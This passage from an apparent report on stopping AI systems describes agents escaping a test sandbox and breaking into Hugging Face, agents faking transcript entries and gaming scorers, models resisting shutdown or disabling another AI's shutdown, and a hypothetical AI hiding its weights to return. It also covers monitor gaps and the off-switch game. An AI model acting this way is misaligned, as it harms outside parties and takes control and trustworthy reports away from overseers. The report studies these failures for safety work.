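- **Shared targets.** If a hundred agents each send a supplier's website ten requests a second, the site receives a thousand.
- **Agents that create agents.** A new agent should share its creator's allowance. Otherwise an agent could get another $5,000 by starting a helper.
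- **Successive periods.** A cap of $5,000 a day still allows $150,000 in 30 days, so the company also needs a monthly cap.

Enforcing a joint cap requires every payment to pass through the same counter. The counter should fail closed, as the Unfireable Safety Kernel does, so a fault in it can stop all the agents.

### The Infinity Machine's limits

The Infinity Machine (Ganesan, 2026) is a research agent that can also propose changes to itself. Its "genome" contains the prompts, tools and memory that the agent may change. Its "kernel" controls scoring and spending, and the agent cannot write to it.

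At first, each research session had a budget, but individual runs had no spending cap. One run lasted 40 minutes and cost $7.15, which pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. Ganesan then added a default cap of $4 per run. The kernel checks the run's spending before every call to the AI model and ends the run if it has reached the cap. With that cap, the expensive run would have stopped near $4 and the session near $10.73.

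Spending can still exceed both limits. A run may exceed its cap by the cost of its last model call. The session budget prevents new runs from starting but lets current ones continue, so each could spend up to about $4 more after the budget runs out. Five of the 104 recorded runs in the main experiments hit the cap. A cap on model usage alone would not limit other costs. On one problem, model usage cost $9.47, while renting the graphics processor cost about $25 or more.

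The kernel also tests proposed changes to the genome. It rejects a change if the system's scores fall by more than a small margin or its costs rise to more than 1.5 times the previous level. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change until a person reviews it.

A large improvement is suspicious because it may come from a flaw in the scoring. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network for adding numbers. An agent appeared to reduce the network from five parameters to one by rewriting the other four as constants, which the scoring program did not count.

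The rule for holding changes has had little testing. Ganesan reports only one self-written change that reached the kernel's tests. It scored 0.944 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the existing version, and both versions scored 1.000 on the other set. The kernel rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run. Scores cannot exceed 1, so no change could have gained more than 0.073 on either set, too little to trip the 0.3 threshold. A threshold for suspicious gains should account for how much room for improvement is left.

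The operator can reverse any accepted change by returning to an earlier version. This removes a bad change from the system, but it cannot undo anything the system did outside its sandbox while the change was active.

### When "off" is not the safe state

Suppose a breaker halts the payment program after the bank accepts a $300 transfer but before the program records it. When the program restarts, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore any repeat of that number.

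To stop this system safely, the payment program rejects new requests, queries the bank for the status of payments already sent, and halts once each payment is complete or cancelled. A program outside the agent should carry out these steps, because a hostile agent could use the extra time to send more money. The procedure also needs a time limit in case the bank does not respond.

A moving vehicle is harder to stop safely. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels another 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres. It needs steering throughout that distance, and stopping in a busy lane could cause a collision from behind. The safe state is usually parked off the road. The breaker should take control away from the AI system but leave the car's power on, so that a simpler backup controller with its own sensors can stop the car.

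Software can also save its work as it runs, so that less is lost when it is stopped. In an early version of the Infinity Machine, the kernel discarded the work of any agent that reached its step limit. Now each agent has to keep its latest solution saved, because the spending cap can end a run at any point, and the kernel keeps the last saved state. Operators may be more willing to stop a system quickly if they would lose only a few minutes of work.

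### Restarting the system

Stopping a system often leaves the cause of the problem in place. For example, if a payment agent followed instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, it may read the same invoice after a restart and follow them again.

Automatic restarts can turn one capped loss into many. A faulty agent could lose $5,000 in five minutes, stop at its cap, and restart ten minutes later with a new allowance. If it repeated this every 15 minutes for an eight-hour night, it would go through 32 cycles and lose $160,000. Losses from before a restart therefore have to keep counting toward the cap.

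Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they stop. It may treat a deliberate halt as a crash and restart the agent. To prevent this, the breaker should record a stop order where the agent cannot change it, and the supervisor should not restart the agent until an authorised person clears the order. That person should not be under pressure to restore the service quickly. For serious incidents, a second person should also approve clearing the order. The Guillotine design similarly requires more votes to relax restrictions than to tighten them.

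Before clearing the alarm, the reviewers need to know:

- what tripped the breaker, and whether it was a false trip;
- what happened to each action that was under way;
- whether the agent left behind scheduled jobs, new accounts or other agents;
- whether the cause remains in its instructions, memory or inbox.

If the company cannot answer these questions from the logs, it is safer to start an approved copy with new credentials than to resume the old one. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnostics. In this mode, the payment agent could read invoices and propose payments but not send them. The company could then let it make payments under a low cap and raise the cap gradually.

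Waiting for a person to investigate every minor alarm is too slow. If a brief network overload trips the breaker, one automatic restart is reasonable because the cause may have gone. If the breaker trips again soon afterwards, the agent should stay stopped until a person has investigated.

### Copies outside the operator's reach

All these measures assume that the operator controls the machine the AI runs on. A developer cannot recall model weights after other people have downloaded them. Removing the file from the developer's website only prevents new downloads from that site. Existing copies will still run, and their owners can make more. Switches built into chips could limit where those copies run, but current chips do not have them.

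Axios reports that AI companies are experimenting with ways to shut down the resources that rogue agents need to keep operating. This becomes harder when the resources belong to other people. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what authorities would need in an emergency:

- **Ways to find the copies.** Investigators would have to identify the hardware, for example by tracing internet addresses. Hidden marks in AI-generated text (watermarks) might help.
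- **Ways to limit their spread.** Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people. Security teams could repair weaknesses that an AI might exploit, and public campaigns could urge people not to help it.
- **Ways to shut them down.** This is fairly simple if the copies are all in known data centres. If they have spread to personal computers, it may be impossible.
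- **Breakers on other systems.** Power grids, stock markets and supply chains need their own safeguards against failures that spread from one part to another.

Removing most of a system's copies may not be enough to stop it. If a team removes 99 per cent of a thousand copies and the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be more than a thousand again within a week.

Barnett and colleagues consider it already practical to track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but say there are not yet even working prototypes for tracking chips through their own hardware or for making models that run only on particular chips. Shipment records and inspections would help authorities reach large data centres, but not a copy of an AI system on someone's home computer.

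A contained AI might also leave itself a way to return. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When authorities appear to be lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the model, which might run very slowly but could use what it had learned from its first attempt.

Gruetzemacher describes two more levels of response for incidents beyond a single facility. At the first, authorities restrict cloud regions, networks or robots. At the second, they shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, over wide areas. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the second level because a false trip could itself be a catastrophe.

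### Shutting down the internet and other extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND in November 2025, examines three options for countering an AI that has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer looked for actions that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

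The first option is to shut down the internet. A government could interfere with the protocols that networks use to direct traffic, disrupt the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. Vermeer finds serious technical and logistical barriers to all of these. The internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so a complete shutdown is unlikely. Even a partial shutdown would severely disrupt essential services. It could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but copies that did not need a connection could keep running.

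Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown can disrupt an AI, though the AI would probably continue to spread. A partial shutdown would therefore be most useful if people could find and remove its copies during the disruption.

The second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field by a factor of ten, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off such a pulse.

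Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Vermeer argues that this option would make sense only if the pulses damaged enough of the right equipment, the United States had enough suitable weapons, and the attack did more harm to the AI than to people's ability to respond. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, even though the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war. Meeting all four conditions at short notice seems very unlikely.

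The third option is to use other AI systems. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, while a "hunter/killer" AI would search for and destroy it. Both ideas are speculative, and people could lose control of these systems too. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter/killer would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting. He thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI that people had already contained.

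Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably stop a globally distributed AI, which makes preventing that situation far more important. Governments would need to plan together in advance, since sudden action by one country would be dangerous and probably insufficient. Gruetzemacher identifies one method that should work, which is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment before reconnecting. He doubts anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

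## How AI systems have behaved under alarms and shutdown orders

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. It was also an unplanned test of whether a developer could notice its own agents misbehaving and stop them. Researchers have separately run experiments on the narrower question of whether an AI system stops when told to.

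### The July 2026 incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it kept the agents in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could still fetch software packages from an internal store, which agents in other runs also used. The timeline that OpenAI published in August begins with earlier runs that misused the same store:

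| Date (UTC) | What happened | What a breaker could have measured |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents wrote a file of their own to the package store | Unusual writes |
| 26 May | Agents used the store to reach outside computers | Connections to unapproved addresses |
| 26 June | Agents created two administrator accounts on the store | Accounts that no person had requested |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | The alarm itself |
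| 5 July | After an outage, staff opened a security incident and took the store offline | The outage |
| 6 July | Staff brought a rebuilt store online, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed | Blocked attempts |
| 8 July | Agents regained outside access | Connections to unapproved addresses |
| 11 July | Agents reached Hugging Face's systems | Connections to unapproved addresses |
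| 19 July | Another alarm sounded at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 | The alarm itself |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the alarm on 19 July, but staff did not find evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

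METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days, with a third from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board on the package store and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

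At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July the victim, Hugging Face, locked out the remaining agents. One of them told the others that its credentials no longer worked, and others decided to wait for access to return. The mass shutdown and Hugging Face's defences therefore did more to end the attack than any alarm at OpenAI.

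### Why no breaker tripped

The administrator accounts would have been a good trigger for a circuit breaker. People seldom create such accounts and normally request them first, so a breaker that tripped on unrequested accounts would rarely have tripped by mistake. It would have tripped fifteen days before the agents reached Hugging Face. A breaker on unapproved outside connections could have tripped in May and again on 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

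The first writes in April would have been harder to use as a trigger. METR found that agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so a breaker that tripped on every write would have interrupted ordinary work. A limit on volume would have been more practical. The relevant part of the store held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, few of which appeared to come from normal use.

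In OpenAI's account, the alarms went to people, who decided what to do. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were passing messages through the store and using it to move around the network, but advised that stopping the run was not required. Strange network traffic is expected in a hacking test, which may have made this alarm easier to dismiss.

On 9 July, the sandbox's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. They did not close the route through the package store, which the agents and the rest of OpenAI's research systems relied on.

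Warnings also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. An internal team noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July those leaders did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but it had concentrated on the ones its staff used for coding, not on research runs.

OpenAI removed the shared password from new research runs and blocked the routes it knew about, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another route the next day. Running a trial first, with a few agents and a circuit breaker set to end the run at the first outside connection, could have revealed the remaining weakness at much lower risk.

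Most of the delay came before the alarm. The agents regained outside access eleven and a half days before the alarm on 19 July, and the first stop came five and a half hours after it. The delay after the alarm also did harm, because by 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Stopping every copy took longer still. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. To stop a system quickly, an operator needs an up-to-date list of where it is running.

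### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training runs and evaluations. Its new rules for an alarm work as follows:

1. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most serious alarms page them at any hour.
2. Staff who receive a page may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
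3. OpenAI is building a system that will terminate the evaluation automatically if nobody answers within a short time.

It is also adding decoys and a tool that can find and halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

The second rule matters most, because it changes what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no clear need to stop it. If the new rule had covered that alarm, they would have had to pause the run, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. The third rule will work like a circuit breaker that people can cancel during a short delay, and would deal with an alarm that arrives while everyone is asleep.

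If a notice came after 30 minutes and a decision 30 minutes later, the agents could be paused within an hour. On 19 July, that pause would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 11 July, it would have been too late to prevent the first theft, because the agents went from final preparations to sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials in 29 minutes. It could still have limited the damage, since the agents took most of a day to spread through the rest of the company's systems. The alarm could have prevented the theft only by responding to something earlier, such as the outside connections on 8 July.

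OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, when it knew which behaviour to look for. It did not publish the monitor's false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff would have received one alarm that day or hundreds. The page would also have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had stopped the run.

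Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, and notes that the company has not released the prompt it gave the agents. Much of what the public knows about the incident depends on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws.

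### Attempts to alter the records

Some agents tried to change the records of their own actions. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the supposed scorer worked.

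OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained a few false entries, which misreported the result of a command. These were small, obvious tests, and METR found no case of an agent later erasing something from its transcript. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that METR received, but neither organisation explains the apparent conflict.

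In both cases, investigators could detect the false entries partly because the agents had left traces of setting them up and had not edited their written reasoning. A more careful agent might not leave such clues, and investigators would then need a second record that the agent could not alter.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

OpenAI's responders stopped the July runs from outside, without needing the agents' cooperation. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested how models behave when a shutdown does depend on their cooperation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the published study, which covered thirteen models. Each model requested and solved maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

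Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown came before the task. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2 per cent.

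*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in Palisade's first trials, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time in those trials. Palisade later tried a more strongly worded instruction to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

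### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation?

A model in this experiment has two instructions that it cannot both follow, one to finish the problems and one to let itself be shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argued that this conflict explained the results better than any wish to survive. They and their colleagues at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work first:

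| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown will come only after it finishes the task | 100% |

The fourth version provoked no resistance, although a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted it most. The third and fourth instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials of each. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. In the second version, it did so in 89 per cent of the trials in which Gemini failed to comply at once.

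Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions had not removed all resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed that those instructions worked less well than its own. Even after 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that stopped thousands of agents a day would see several failures daily.

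Readers of the DeepMind post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what theorists have long warned about, whether or not it cares about survival for its own sake. One reader doubted that developers could write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut a model might find. The DeepMind side replied that a goal people give a model in a prompt is less dangerous than one it carries from task to task, because people can change the prompt. This seems right, provided the model follows the clearer prompt. But METR says the instructions in the July incident plainly ruled out the agents' approach, and that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on.

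The July transcripts give little support to a survival drive. Some agents ran experiments that crashed or ended their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. Anthropic's 2025 tests seem to support one, since models threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the overall case for self-preservation as only weakly plausible. It notes that Anthropic's scenario left models no harmless way to preserve their goals, and that some models reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own.

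### Newer tests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test so far in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a stop order at various points, and asked seven models to continue. In the main experiment, which had 63,000 trials, the orders carried a digital signature that the model could ask a separate program to check. In earlier runs, the orders arrived as plain text without signatures. The researchers also hid false orders in files that agents read while working, and the right response to these was to keep going.

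These are the results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which models disobeyed most often:

| Model | Disobeyed, signature check available | Disobeyed, no signature | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
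| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A cautious agent should doubt an unsigned order because anyone could have written it, so ignoring one isn't always a fault. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders, but it also obeyed only one of the false ones. By contrast, anyone who could show Gemini 3.1 Pro a line of text could usually stop it. Signatures make agents less likely to ignore real orders or obey false ones.

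In recordings of real software developers' sessions, models disobeyed 1.4 per cent of orders, and about three-fifths of those refusals came after the program had confirmed that the order's signature was valid. Many of the reasons the models gave concerned unfinished work. Kimi K3, for example, received an order stating that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, and took this as a reason to hurry and finish.

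In 77 per cent of the cases of disobedience without signatures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator therefore has to check that an agent has stopped, and a breaker should cut off its access without waiting for a reply.

These low figures should be read with caution. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded only their responses to the order. AI judges easily recognised the benchmark transcripts as tests, so the models may also have realised they were being tested and behaved better than usual. The experiment also did not examine whether a model would try to prevent an order from being sent. An agent that obeys an order to stop can still do a great deal of harm before it receives one. GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed at most 0.3 per cent of the signed orders, yet agents running on it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

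Some tasks in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents access to the shutdown controls. In one, an agent had to preserve a training run before a cost limit ended it. The agent could save the work and request an extension, or break the rules and interfere with the limit. Other tasks offered different rule-breaking shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget. Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases.

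Blocking the permitted route increased the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agents that success was critical did not increase it much. The July incident followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator can reduce the risk by removing impossible tasks and giving agents an approved way to report that they are stuck.

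Models may also protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system with which it had worked well. The prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves without such language in the prompts. The difference is a reason to be careful about letting one AI agent decide whether to stop another, especially if they have worked together.

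### Why most goals give a reason to avoid being stopped

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that agents tend to protect themselves, even without an instinct for survival. Suppose an agent scores one point for finishing a task and has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down first. Its expected score is 0.9. Preventing the shutdown would raise this to 1, so the agent has a reason to do so unless something else in its goals counts against it by more than 0.1. The same reasoning applies to almost any task that the agent cannot finish once it is shut down.

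Thorstad accepts that staying active helps with many goals, but denies that this makes resistance to shutdown likely. An agent usually has several goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people want. If that goal has enough weight, the agent will accept the shutdown even though staying active would help with its other goals. The argument that agents will resist therefore depends on their goals and how they weigh them. Thorstad adds that anyone who uses this argument to predict catastrophe must show that agents would resist even when continuing would cause a catastrophe that defeats many of their own goals.

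Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected result of continuing to run will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Some natural ways of avoiding the conclusion involve rejecting this assumption. For example, a developer might train an agent to treat interference as bad in itself.

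### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure about what people want. The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a system that tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what would benefit them. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the system thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm:

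- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting a person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones.

The system does best by leaving the off switch alone, because a person's decision to stop it gives it useful information about its own goal. This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability *q*, letting them decide is worth 10*q* − 4, while acting without asking is worth 2, so letting them decide is better only when *q* is above 0.6. If the system is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, the person has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for letting them decide to be better. A very confident system therefore has little reason to accept correction, even if its confidence is misplaced.

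In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) argues that any approach in which the AI lets people decide whether to shut it down requires them to judge well and act on that judgement. He doubts that either is guaranteed, since people may misjudge an advanced system or want to keep its benefits. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff understood fairly accurately what the agents were doing but still let the run continue.

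### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea that Goldstein and Robinson and others had also explored. The AI's second goal would be a useful job, which it would pursue only if it could not shut itself down. A weak system would do the job because it could not reach the off switch, but a system that had become dangerously capable would reach the switch and use it.

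The design has two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that an AI with any dangerous ability can reach the switch. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it, and tell the AI the address. The AI would then have a reason to trip the switch instead of avoiding it.

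Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI if four conditions held:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI immediately gets out and presses the switch.
4. People then stop building more capable AI.

In Conitzer's short proof, developers test a weaker system that can reach the switch before they build a dangerous one. The weaker system shuts itself down, and the developers stop there. Conitzer calls the conditions strong and presents the proof mainly as a way to expose what could go wrong.

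The first condition requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, including some that nobody has seen. The second fails if abilities jump suddenly from one model to the next. The third depends on the AI pursuing its stated goal as intended. The AI might instead delay the shutdown to finish its other work, copy itself first to make sure the shutdown succeeds, or do something destructive to make people switch it off. Conitzer would tell it to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but acknowledges that these instructions are hard to make precise. Training might also give the AI goals that its developers did not intend.

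Even if the valve worked, an AI might waste time looking for the switch, although Conitzer expects developers to be able to make it give up after a short search. A society could also come to depend on a system that runs safely for years and then finds a way to shut down. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve.

The fourth condition depends on people, who may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Conitzer thinks restarting could be reasonable after carefully studying the cause, but repeated restarts would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that the package store had been compromised.

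## Deciding who may order a shutdown, and rehearsing it

The OpenAI staff who let the run continue on 27 June 2026 could have stopped it. Whether people use a shutdown switch depends on who has the authority, what they would lose by using it and how certain they have to be. The person who orders a shutdown need not be the one who carries it out. Recent American proposals leave the shutdown mechanisms with the AI companies and differ over who may order the companies to use them.

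### Who holds the switch

Suppose a company's payment agent runs on a model that another firm developed and hosts. The company can watch its own bank account and cut the agent off within minutes. But it loses money while its invoices go unpaid, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. It also has no way to stop other customers' agents, so if the fault is in the model, each customer has to discover it separately.

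The developer can stop the model for everyone at once, but it sees less of what happens inside its customers' systems. It also has a larger conflict of interest, because a shutdown costs it revenue and sends customers to its rivals.

A government doesn't lose sales when it orders a shutdown, and it can compel a company that refuses to act. However, it learns about most problems from the companies themselves, which causes delay, and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike.

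An attacker might also steal the authority to order a shutdown and use it to stop a service that millions of people use. A misbehaving agent could use stolen access, such as the security credentials that OpenAI's agents read in July, to block a shutdown.

Requiring several people to agree makes theft and abuse harder but slows the decision. Suppose each of three people has a 90 per cent chance of answering a call within ten minutes, and a 1 per cent chance each year of losing their authority to an attacker. If these chances are independent, and everyone who answers agrees to the stop, the rules compare as follows:

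| Who must agree | Stop ordered within ten minutes | Attacker can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three would cause a delay more than a quarter of the time. A company could let any one of them order a short pause, which is easy to reverse, but require two to order a long shutdown. The three should not share an office or a login system.

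### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026

On a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

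A developer can therefore switch off a model worldwide very quickly if the model runs only on servers the developer controls. The case also shows that an order to cut off some users can end up cutting off everyone if the developer can't tell users apart. Anthropic could have kept the models running for other users if it had known which ones were foreign nationals.

The government did not publish the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that new rules usually require. The Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

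Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because it depends on what the department was trying to control:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain products, which arguably includes a model's help with a cyberattack. This would justify a total ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.
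- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal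 evidence.

The public record doesn't show who was right, but there were grounds for suspicion. The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves a political motive, but it is hard to rule one out without published standards for such orders.

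The government later allowed Anthropic to release the models to some trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* in Tom's Hardware. Most customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

In its statement, Anthropic supports a legal process for the government to block unsafe models, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

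### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In July, two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would create such a procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
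- It offers that system to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of the act becoming law and every year after, so coverage could change considerably.

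The department would require each company to be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from running;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
4. shut the system down.

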